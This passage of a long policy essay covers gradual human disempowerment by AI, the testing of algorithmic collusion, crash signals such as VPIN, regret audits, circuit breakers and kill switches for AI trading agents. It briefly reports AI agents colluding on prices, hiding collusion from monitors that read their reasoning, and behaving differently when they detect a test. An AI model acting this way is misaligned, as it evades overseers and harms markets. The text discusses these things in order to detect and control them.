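2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
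3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

The second step is the most original. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, even if its leaders care nothing for them. A government funded by oil has less need to do this, and so might one funded by taxes on automated firms. Culture has been limited in a similar way, because a way of life that left its followers unable to work or raise children would tend to die out with them. If machines did the work and spread the ideas,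 such a way of life could last much longer.

The fifth step is the positive feedback loop. Automated industries could use their wealth to lobby for weaker rules, which would bring them more wealth. Media made largely by AI could persuade voters that human oversight is old-fashioned. But feedback can also preserve a good situation, as when well-paid voters elect governments that protect their pay. A critic of the paper asked why the three systems, which start out healthy, would not keep one another healthy. In Flint's terms, the systems may have two basins of attraction, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how things would get worse within the bad basin more clearly than what would move the systems into it.

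In such a future, people could keep their formal rights after losing real influence. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines a 2049 in which elections still take place, but representatives merely approve what algorithms recommend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI would not meet that standard by itself, since people also depend on electricity but can still change the laws that govern power companies.

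### Could ownership, taxes and votes survive?

The 2025 critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that they would all lose control. Unless AI systems can own property, all the income from the machines goes to their human owners. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still decide which goods and culture sold.

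The critique also doubts that the people at the top would allow themselves to lose power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so a deal might need only a few dozen people, and truthful AI advisers could warn them early. It therefore expects power to concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials. It estimates that a future in which developers solve alignment but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

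The difference between those outcomes might be small for most people, since they would lose their influence either way. It matters more to an overseer, because if a small group holds power, there is somebody to sue, tax or vote out while the courts and elections still work.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through registered companies, which could own property and which investigators could trace to a responsible person. One objection is that these companies might end up owning much of the economy. The paper argues in response that governments can tax their assets and redistribute the money, and that without such a system the profits from automation may go to the few companies that develop AI.

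Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that redistribution can make up for lost wages but shifts the burden to the state, which must then keep serving people who no longer pay for it or staff it. Critics reply, correctly, that property has always depended on the state. But one defender of the paper pointed out that workers who lose their savings today can still earn a living. People who lived entirely on dividends or benefits could not, so a single bad government could do them far more harm.

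The human owners of a vast machine economy are often compared to constitutional monarchs. In Robert Wiblin's interview with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, they resemble kings who nominally own everything and decide almost nothing. According to the interview, people might still keep their property, since supporting them would cost such an economy very little. A commenter on the 2025 critique objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. On that reading, the history of monarchy is better evidence that people would lose control in an open struggle than that they would lose it gradually without noticing.

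In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds it back, so society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects movements, countermovements and conflict, perhaps set off merely by the expectation of very powerful AI. Leaving this out is a real weakness, and the open letter from AI company employees in July 2026 is a small example of the resistance he has in mind. But resistance can fail, as in Critch's variant with the adapting banks, where the web survives public opposition because too many people depend on it.

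Two other criticisms question the paper's premises. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the paper overrates how well society serves people now. If so, people may be less able to notice and correct a drift than the paper assumes, which would make the danger greater. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power would be bad at all. Aristocrats lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But their power passed to other people. Whether a transfer to machines could be equally good depends on whether the machines have interests that matter morally, and neither economic data nor the history of aristocracy can settle that.

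### What can be measured now

The two scenarios share several premises, which differ in how far anyone can test them today:

| Premise | Can anyone measure it now? |
|---|---|
| Automated firms outcompete the rest | Yes, by following similar firms over time |
| Firms let AI act without checks | Yes, by asking what their agents may do |
| Automated firms trade mostly with one another | Only if payment records show which firms are automated |
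| The economy needs less human work | Partly, from labor's share of income |
| Owners and voters lose real influence | Only roughly, because formal rights may hide the loss |
| People cannot regain that influence | Not in advance |

The best figure so far on the second premise comes from the 2026 survey of British financial firms, in which only about 2% let agents start and carry out actions with little human involvement. That is far from a production web, but finance is heavily regulated, and a lightly regulated industry might look different. A single survey also can't show the trend. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Firms would find that figure harder to describe favorably than their policies on human oversight.

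A person's sign-off on work may not show that people control it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs in practice, considers teams of people and AI in which the AI shifts the values that the team's work expresses. If such teams outcompete people working alone, a growing share of important work will reflect the shifted values, even though a person took part in all of it.

Labor's share of income is the best-established measure. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60% of US GDP went to people for their work, based on data that end in 2024 at the latest. This baseline predates the common use of AI agents, so it doesn't measure their effects.

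A fall in labor's share would also be ambiguous. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. If automation raises output to 1,000 and wages to 120, workers earn twice as much, but their share drops from 60% to 12%, and a strike would threaten a much smaller part of the economy. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions. Nor does it measure who receives the rest of the income, so it could be the same in a country where everyone owned part of the automated firms as in one where ten families owned them all.

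Culture is harder still to measure. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index that averages four scores between 0 and 1: how much popular culture people create, how much of its distribution they decide, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse the AI-made or AI-selected part is. Each jurisdiction would set its own weights. If a country scores 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7, its index is 0.65 with equal weights, but 0.38 if distribution counts for 70% and the other three for 10% each. A government that wanted to look good could choose equal weights, even if algorithms decided most of what its citizens saw.

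## How can an overseer tell that such a pressure is at work?

Labor's share of income could fall because of a process that nobody controls, or because a few large employers secretly agreed to hold down wages. An overseer needs to know which, since only the employers could be ordered to stop. Three tests, drawn from features of Critch's restaurant walk, can help. The first is to replace some of the participants and see whether the outcome stays the same. The second is to disturb the process and see whether it returns to its course. The third is to change one rule and see whether the direction changes.

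Researchers have already run all of these tests on AI agents. Saxena and colleagues replaced one forecaster in their simulated market, and bubbles still formed. Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut on their pricing programs, and high prices usually returned. Pilgrim and colleagues changed what their agents had to pay for, and accuracy fell instead of rising. The tests can also indicate where the pressure comes from. In Lee's pricing experiment, replacing the model changed the outcome a great deal, so the model was the source of much of the pressure.

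The tests can mislead, though. Replacing one copy of a model with another shows only that copies behave alike. Unusually high prices tend to fall anyway, so if an overseer steps in only when prices are that high, they will seem to recover from the disturbance. The overseer has to compare them with prices at similar moments when nobody stepped in. An outcome can also drift while the rules stay the same, which is why Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition.

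### Where the tests are possible

| Test | In a simulation | In a live market | After the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace participants | Swap one AI model for another | Rarely, since few overseers can order firms to leave | Study firms that closed or changed suppliers |
| Disturb the process | Force a price cut or add false news | Only with small, harmless pushes | Study breakdowns and unusually large orders |
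| Change one rule | Change a fee and run the market again | Try the rule in some markets but not others | Compare places that changed a law with places that did not |

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports that San Francisco banned automated rent-setting. If rents there then fell relative to rents in similar cities, an overseer could infer that the software had probably been raising them. If they did not, the pressure may come from the housing market itself, or landlords may have ignored the ban.

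An overseer can test a penalty in a simulation before any legislature votes on it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests one that charges simulated sellers for the estimated damage their high prices do. The penalty took the largest share of profits while prices stayed above the competitive level, and shrank as prices came back down.

However, a simulation contains only what its designers put in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, warns of a wide gap between the simplified systems researchers test and the ones companies deploy. The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results, so researchers need many runs. An agent may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions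 tests. Researchers can check for this by telling the agent in some runs that it is being evaluated and in others that nobody is monitoring it, while keeping everything else the same.

Central banks are building a simulation that could run all three tests. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market with LLM portfolio managers. They plan to compare these managers with others that follow fixed rules, put the market under stress, try out interventions, and study what makes the managers' decisions more or less alike. The BIS announced the project in June, before it had any results. The findings will apply to real markets only to the extent that the simulated managers resemble the ones that firms use.

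### Who holds the records

Researchers can record everything that happens in a simulation, but an overseer of a live market depends on records that others keep. Lists of completed trades are not enough because they leave out withdrawn offers and failed attempts to trade. An order-level audit trail includes these by tracking each order from when a trader places it until someone accepts or cancels it.

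The American version, the Consolidated Audit Trail, covers shares and options. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that a group of 29 exchanges and associations governs it and the industry pays for it. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to own and run the system itself, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still report much the same data. Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the proposal would repeal Rule 613, the regulation that created the audit trail. The SEC is taking comments until January 25, 2027, and the existing rule applies until it makes a final decision.

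One aim of the SEC's proposed overhaul is to cut costs, Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. Lyudvig (2026) reports in *SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail* that SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, had already called for changes to the funding and oversight. But having Congress pay for the database does not in itself make it cheaper, and it would make the SEC's view of the market depend on continued funding from Congress.

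The audit trail also leaves out futures, so an overseer would have to combine it with the futures exchange's records to follow a crash that spreads from futures to shares, as the 2010 crash did.

### Identifying agents

No comparable record exists for AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate on behalf of different organizations. Even a complete list of orders would not show whether 100 traders had all consulted the same model.

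*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes what such a record would need. When agents from two companies make a deal, each company logs only its own side, and an investigator may be unable to match the two logs. The companies could use a shared identity system that links every agent to a person or organization others can verify, along with a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each company would add a cryptographic signature to its own entries. If the buyer's log gives a price of $10,000 and the seller's gives $20,000, the signatures would prevent either company from changing its entry unnoticed, though they would not show which price is right.

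The Australian report lists options, without prescribing any, and identifies who could carry them out. A company can review its own agents' messages and written reasoning, and test its agents against simulated counterparts. A platform, such as an online marketplace, can require companies to report incidents, share monitoring data and take part in joint tests. It can also look for patterns that no single company would see, such as many sellers changing prices at the same time.

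The platform has to make these measures compulsory, because a company that profits from its agents' collusion has little reason to look for it. But a platform that takes a percentage of every sale may also profit from high prices, so it might need an overseer too. If developers train agents to avoid suspicious remarks, the agents may carry on colluding without making them, and reading their reasoning might no longer reveal the collusion.

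Some agent identifiers are already in use. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let Australian merchants and banks see that an AI agent made a purchase instead of the cardholder. That alone would not show how many agents share a model. Identifiers can also give a false count, because one operator may register the same agent under many names. No platform can require registration on the open internet, and the infrastructure to monitor whole populations of agents there does not yet exist.

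### Did VPIN predict the flash crash?

Good records might also let an overseer spot trouble before it starts. *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2010) says that a measure called VPIN captured growing danger in the hours and days before the 2010 crash. VPIN, or "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading", measures how one-sided trading is. If nearly everyone is selling, market makers end up holding contracts that are losing value, and they may leave the market to protect themselves.

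To calculate VPIN, one divides trading into buckets of equal volume, such as 40,000 E-mini contracts, or about a fiftieth of an average day's volume. Suppose traders eager to sell account for 26,000 contracts in one bucket and traders eager to buy account for 14,000. The difference of 12,000 is 0.3 of the bucket. VPIN is the average of this fraction over recent buckets.

The trading data did not show which side was eager, so the original version of VPIN estimated this from price changes. It counted all the contracts traded in a minute as buying if the price had risen since the previous minute, and as selling if it had fallen. *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2011) showed that this shortcut makes VPIN rise whenever trading gets busier. Suppose the price is equally likely to rise or fall each minute. If 4,000 contracts trade per minute, a bucket of 40,000 contracts covers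 ten minutes, in which buying and selling partly cancel out, and the average fraction is about 0.25. If 20,000 trade per minute, the bucket covers only two minutes and the average is 0.5, so VPIN doubles even though trading is no more one-sided.

Easley and colleagues also wrote that VPIN had reached the highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large sell program started. Andersen and Bondarenko could not confirm this. In their data, which began in January 2008, VPIN had been higher on 26 earlier days, about once a month, and it reached its record high only after the crash. A newer version of VPIN had been higher on 49 earlier days.

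Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012) replied that their critics were confused about the method. They later argued that VPIN had stayed higher than 99% of its usual readings for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, found that it had spent that hour above roughly 95% of its usual readings, as it had on 39 earlier days.

Andersen and Bondarenko also tried a simpler signal based on the VIX index, which uses option prices to estimate how much the stock market will move over the next month. They divided the VIX by its own average over the previous month. At 2 p.m. on the day of the crash, this ratio was close to its 99th percentile, while the newer VPIN was at about its 80th. The comparison shows that VPIN was not uniquely informative, though they did not propose the ratio as a crash detector. VPIN tends to be high before volatile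 periods, but so do many ordinary measures of how busy a market is. Andersen and Bondarenko have the stronger case because they tested whether VPIN added anything to those measures and found that it did not.

### Alarms for rare events

VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so it can pass its 99% level on more than 1% of days. Over 500 days, about 250 readings will be in the top 1%, and they could all fall within five days or be spread over 100. Andersen and Bondarenko found that the newer VPIN passed its 99% level on 3.1% of days, or about eight days a year. Easley and colleagues had suggested that a regulator might, for example, halt trading temporarily whenever VPIN passed its 90% level. By Andersen and Bondarenko's figures, this would have halted trading on about 16% of days.

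Even a much better signal would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a market crashes on one day in 1,000, and a signal is on before 90% of crashes but also on 3% of other days. Over 1,000 days, the signal will produce about 30 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones, so about one alarm in 34 is real. That is fine if an alarm leads an analyst to spend an hour looking at the data, but not if it stops trading.

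With so few crashes to learn from, a useless signal can look good. If researchers try 20 unrelated signals that are each on 5% of the time by chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one was on before a given crash. VPIN has many adjustable settings, and one later study searched thousands of combinations for the version that best predicted volatility. To test a signal fairly, researchers would have to fix the formula and the alarm level in advance and then wait for new crashes. That could take decades, and the traders and their software would change in the meantime. Overseers could get an answer sooner by testing signals on smaller price drops, provided small drops and crashes have the same causes.

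### Could the seller have earned more?

Collusion is easier to test for than a coming crash, because sellers may set thousands of prices a year. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that asks whether a seller could have earned more with other prices, given what its rivals charged. They call the missed profit "regret":

regret = average profit with the best replacement prices − average actual profit

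In the two-seller market described earlier, each seller earns 34 when both charge the monopoly price. Either could have earned 41 by undercutting the other, so each has a regret of 7 per period. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither could have earned more by changing its price alone, so regret is zero. A program that is still learning will make some mistakes, but its regret should shrink toward zero over time.

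The audit checks separately whether replacing each price the seller charged with another would have earned more. Hartline and colleagues show why with the example of a seller who can recognize customers unwilling to pay much. The seller charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all customers would have earned more, so an audit that tested only single prices would find nothing wrong. But the seller would have earned more by changing every 0.66 to 0.60, which suggests that it was avoiding competition for the customers willing to pay more.

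A regulator can't observe what a seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The pricing program therefore has to try different prices occasionally and log the price, the quantity sold and the probability it gave to each price. If the program charges 1.50 in one of every 20 rounds and sells 1,000 units in those rounds, the regulator can estimate that the seller would have sold about 20,000 by always charging 1.50. Originally, a program had to try every possible price to be auditable, but the 2025 version by Hartline, Wang and Zhang drops this requirement. It estimates sales at an untried price using sales at the next lower price the seller did try. A seller passes if its regret is small even with this generous estimate.

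This approach avoids some problems with inspecting the software itself. Reading source code is expensive, could expose trade secrets, and reveals little about a neural network. Testing a program on invented market data covers only a small fraction of the situations it will meet.

The main objection is that the audit ignores how rivals would react. Hartline and colleagues quote the American judge Stephen Breyer, who asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. In the earlier example, the slow seller charges 1.64 because its rival's faster software will match any cut. If the rival's price had stayed at 1.55, the slow seller could have earned about 1.6 more per period by charging 1.50. A strict audit would therefore fail the slow seller and pass the fast one, whose quick reactions keep prices up. Hartline and colleagues answer that every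 seller could comply, because some programs keep regret low whatever rivals do. But in this example the audit would still fail the seller that seems less responsible for the high prices.

Sellers can also pass by appearing to have higher costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang had two Q-learning programs compete for a million rounds, and in most runs the programs settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 instead of the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's true cost was 0.10, so its regret was about 0.012, twice the example limit of 0.006. But if the regulator thought the cost might be as high as 0.30, the estimated regret dropped to about 0.003 and the seller passed, because high costs would justify high prices. So the regulator would have to investigate what costs are reasonable in that industry.

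*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that some coordination escapes both regret audits and tests for high prices, and suggests asking how many independent decision-makers a market contains.

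## What can interrupt a process that is already running?

An overseer may need to stop a process before knowing what caused it, and stock exchanges have the most practice at this. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. The next year the American financial industry adopted market-wide circuit breakers. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), their stated purpose was to improve the flow of information at such times and give traders more opportunity to assess it.

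### How exchanges stop trading

American exchanges now have circuit breakers for the whole market, for single shares and for sudden moves in futures:

| Circuit breaker | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below its last close before 3:25 p.m. | All shares and options stop for at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% at any time of day | Trading ends for the day |
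| Price band | A share moves 5% (large companies) or 10% (most others) from its recent average | Nobody can trade outside the band, and a five-minute pause may follow |
| Very short pause | A futures price moves too far in a very short time | Trading stops for seconds |

NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that the 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. After a 7% halt, the index has to be down 13% before trading stops again. During a halt, traders can still enter and cancel orders. The exchange then holds an auction that sets a single opening price for each stock. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, trading in S&P 500 futures stops if and only if the stock market does. If the futures alone fall 7%, trading in them continues, but nobody can offer to sell at a lower price.

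The exchanges introduced price bands for individual stocks after the 2010 flash crash, when Accenture briefly traded at one cent. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company whose shares have averaged $25 over the past five minutes and can therefore trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest asking price drops to $23.75, the exchange waits 15 seconds for someone to accept the offer or for the seller to withdraw it. If neither happens, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. In 2025, stocks reached the edge of their bands 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed, or about 43 a day, because the offers were usually accepted or withdrawn within the 15 seconds.

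The shortest pauses resemble the five-second one that stopped the E-mini in 2010. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes how the exchange uses a pause to collect orders and calculate the price at which trading would resume. If that price is within an acceptable range, the market reopens. Otherwise the exchange extends the pause, up to a fixed number of times. CME said several ten-second pauses in December 2018 had prevented an even steeper fall, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018), but the exchange had no way of knowing how far prices would have fallen without them.

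### What a halt changes

A halt interrupts the loop in which falling prices cause more sales. Suppose that every fall of 1% triggers sales that push prices down by another 0.8%. A first fall of 2% then leads to further falls of 1.6%, 1.28% and so on, and the total is

total fall = first fall / (1 − 0.8) = 10%

A 7% circuit breaker would pause this fall after six rounds, at about 7.4%. If enough buyers arrive during the halt to reduce each further drop from 0.8 to 0.4 times the previous one, the fall will end at about 7.8%. If no buyers arrive, it will continue to 10% once trading resumes.

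A halt also leaves the reasons for selling in place. When trading in the E-mini stopped in 2010, the fund's program still had more than half of its 75,000 contracts to sell. Investors who owe money to a lender by evening still owe it after a 15-minute break. If bad news has made shares less valuable, a halt only delays the correct price. It also blocks people from selling when they need cash for reasons unrelated to the crash.

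### China's four days

The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 45% between June and August 2015. In response, regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that took effect on January 1, 2016. A 5% move in either direction would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, describes the rule's first four trading days. On Monday, January 4, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7%, which closed the market. The index reached neither threshold on Tuesday or Wednesday. On Thursday it was down 5% at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. When trading resumed, it took one minute for the index to be down 7%, DW reported. Thursday was the shortest trading day ever recorded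 in China, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since December 31, BOFIT (2016) calculated.

Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets.

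The thresholds were low for such a volatile market. The CSI 300 had moved more than 5% on 13 days in 2015, according to figures in Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge*. The thresholds were also so close together that, after the first halt, a fall of only two more percentage points would stop trading until the next morning. In the United States, the index has to fall another six percentage points to trigger the second halt, which also lasts about 15 minutes.

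### The magnet effect

An investor who expects a trading halt has a reason to sell before it starts. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) describes a trader thinking on the morning of January 4 that if the index began to fall, it would be best to sell quickly, before trading stopped. Each sale brings the halt closer and gives the next trader more reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it means that a circuit breaker meant to interrupt one feedback loop can start another.

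The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this effect theoretically in 1994. A later model, which MIT Sloan describes, compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With the circuit breaker, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, and the chance of a halt rises faster and faster.

The magnet effect is hard to find in real data because prices always fall before a halt, and when the fall stops just short of the threshold, there is no halt to study. Jian and colleagues therefore compared trading in Chinese index futures under the rule with trading in a period without it, when the index also moved far enough to have caused a halt. Sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became more likely as the index fell toward the threshold, but only when the rule was in force. Traders also became keener to trade at once, while the supply of standing offers hardly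 changed. However, neither ordinary volatility nor the overall chance of a fall increased. Because of the comparison, the study is fairly good evidence of a magnet effect in China, though it rests on four trading days.

American evidence is more mixed. A study of the New York Stock Exchange in October 1997, when the market-wide breaker first stopped trading, found behavior consistent with a magnet effect. The next market-wide halt came on March 9, 2020, six minutes after trading opened, according to Texas Public Radio's *How Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work* (2020). Three more followed that month as the pandemic spread.

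Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts, which counts against a magnet effect. On average, selling pressure eased and share returns steadied after trading resumed. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in showing that their rules work. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, which is consistent with a magnet effect but also with an ordinary crash. The center quotes the New York Stock Exchange as reporting that the market steadied near the 7% level on three of the four days. On March 16, the market later fell almost twice as far.

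*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that immediately after the same four halts, prices were more volatile and the gap between bid and asking prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Those purchases matter most, because a halt can weaken the loop only if buyers use the time to return.

Four halts in one month are too few to settle the question, but the contrast with China fits the theory. A trader has less reason to rush if the threshold is rarely reached and the market will reopen in 15 minutes.

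### Stopping AI agents

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on June 30, 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden asked whether markets with AI agents need something similar, such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, along with whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. The Bank's simulation work with the BIS and the Bundesbank could test both ideas.

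Breeden also doubted that a person could approve everything an agent does, calling this "unlikely to be realistic". For example, if an agent makes one decision a second and a person needs a minute to check each one, 60 people have to work at once to supervise that agent. Reviewers given less time for each decision would probably approve nearly everything.

A kill switch that turned off only the AI agents could make a price collapse worse, because everyone else would keep trading and some of those agents might have been the last ones buying. In 2010 the E-mini fell fastest when hardly any buy orders were left. A circuit breaker instead stops buyers and sellers together, so nobody can trade at a price that has collapsed.

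### A simulated breaker for wealth agents

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) tested less drastic measures in a simulated market where AI agents manage clients' savings. The simulation uses past returns on shares in 20 large American companies, and in the main case the agents hold 5% of the market. Each agent forms a view of every share, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Half of the agents automatically sell when prices become more volatile. Nearly a third halve their holdings after a client's portfolio falls more than 15% below its peak.

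These rules are sensible for each client, but they make many agents sell together. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trades pushed the index down by at least 1.4%. Kohli then ran the same simulated markets with various measures in place and compared this figure:

| Measure | Change in joint selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | 0% |
| More personalized views for each client | +6% |
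| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it becomes one-sided | −35% |
| Different risk limits for different agents | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The first result arises from the risk rules in Kohli's simulation. The index falls when those rules make agents sell everything at once, and the rules work the same way whichever company supplied the AI model. Sharing a model matters less than might be expected because agents' views mostly move money from one share to another. An agent that dislikes one company sells that company's shares and buys others, which hardly affects the index. Random changes to the agents' views made them trade far more, which cost clients money without reducing the joint selling.

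Having more providers did reduce the harm when only one of them failed. When Kohli gave a false pessimistic signal to the dominant provider, which served 80% of the agents, the index fell by 1.05%. The same signal given to one of ten equal providers lowered the index by 0.19%. When every provider received the false signal, having more of them made no difference.

The cap is a circuit breaker that applies only to AI agents. When their combined purchases or sales reach 20% of normal daily volume, it limits them to 10%. By itself, it restricted the agents on about 15% of days. A stricter version cut joint selling by 59%, but was active on more than half of all days. With varied risk limits and slower trading also in place, the agents had much less tendency to sell together, so the original cap restricted them on only 0.7% of days.

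No single platform can see how much all the agents are selling, and platforms cannot simply share their clients' trades. Kohli's breaker needs only the total. Each platform adds up its clients' purchases and sales, and a cryptographic method called secure aggregation combines these sums without revealing any of them. In a common version of the method, every pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its sum and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel out in the total. The system also adds a little random noise so that nobody can work out from the total what any one client did.

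The noise matters less as the number of clients grows. With 10 million clients, the breaker worked as well as it did with exact figures, reducing joint selling by 41% in that set of simulations. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered it on many ordinary days, and it reduced joint selling by only 24%.

These percentages should not guide regulation yet. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules instead of using LLMs, and the simulation has no arbitrageurs who might buy when the agents sell. A real LLM might also interpret an announcement as bad for every company at once, whereas the agents' ordinary views are rarely negative about every company at the same time. The more reliable finding is that agents using different models can still sell together if they share risk rules.

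### When a stop can work

A stop has to reach every place where the process can continue. If one exchange halted alone, traders could move to another. American exchanges are due to start overnight trading on December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) requires every venue open at night to enforce the same price bands, generally set at 20%. AI agents that negotiate with one another on the open internet have no comparable venue that could enforce a stop.

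The signal must also arrive before the harm is done. The S&P 500 gives a nearly instant signal, but Kohli's breaker uses daily totals and would have missed the flash crash, which lasted 36 minutes. Platforms could report every minute, but each report reveals a little more about clients. By Kohli's formula, reporting 390 times in a trading day instead of once would require about 20 times as much noise to preserve the same privacy.

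To interrupt a process like this, someone must have authority over all the participants. OpenAI can stop one of its own research jobs within seconds, but not a rival's. The SEC's authority over American exchanges does not extend to a foreign platform whose agents trade similar assets. Kohli's breaker has the same problem, since a platform outside it could sell freely while the others were under the cap.

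Finally, the process needs a safe state to stop in. A shareholder who cannot trade for 15 minutes still owns the shares. But an AI agent may have bought shares and not yet bought protection against a fall in their price. Stopping it between the two trades could leave its client with more risk than before, so a kill switch would need a plan for unfinished trades.

The new overnight rules reflect a similar concern that reopening after a short pause might produce another bad price, because there are few buyers at night. The SEC's order does not automatically pause trading in shares that reach the edge of their bands. If an exchange halts trading in a share, the halt lasts until the night session ends. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) concedes that the bands may keep prices from fully reflecting news, but says that protection from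 wildly wrong prices justifies this.

### Pressures that are too slow to halt

Circuit breakers react to the speed of a price change. A share's price band moves with its recent average, so a share that lost 1% every five minutes would never reach the edge of its band, although it would be down 11% after an hour. The market-wide breaker would catch a similar decline across the whole market because it measures from the previous day's close, but that baseline resets every morning, so it can miss a decline spread over several days.

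Suppose that competing companies each cut spending on safety inspections by 3% a year. No annual cut looks alarming, but after ten years they spend 26% less. An overseer could detect this by comparing spending with its level ten years earlier. Deciding what to halt is harder. Even a short pause can interrupt a market crash, because the reactions that drive it take seconds or minutes and can die down in that time. A pause of 15 minutes or even a year wouldn't end the cost-cutting, because each company would still have cheaper rivals afterward.

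A temporary freeze on cuts might even produce its own magnet effect, because companies that saw it coming would make their cuts early. A one-day suspension would probably also do little to stop pricing algorithms that have learned to keep prices high. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, prices usually recovered soon after a forced cut. To hold back pressures like these, an overseer would need a limit that lasts as long as the competition.

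## Can the rules be changed so that competition pushes in a better direction?

A lasting limit works against the participants' interests, so an overseer has to keep enforcing it. Mechanism design may need less enforcement because it changes which actions benefit the participants. The race for speed in stock trading is a good test case because economists blame it on the single rule that exchanges process orders first come, first served.

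### Making a microsecond worthless

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. They call this a frequent batch auction.

Suppose a firm has offered to sell a share for $100.00 when news makes it worth $100.10. Traders A and B both see the news, and A is a microsecond faster. On an ordinary exchange, A buys the share and makes 10 cents, while B gets nothing. In a batch auction, both orders arrive before the matching starts, so the higher bid wins. If A bids $100.02, B can gain by bidding $100.03, and they keep outbidding each other until almost no profit is left. The share sells for nearly $100.10, so the firm loses almost nothing on its outdated offer. The firm would also usually have had time to withdraw the offer.

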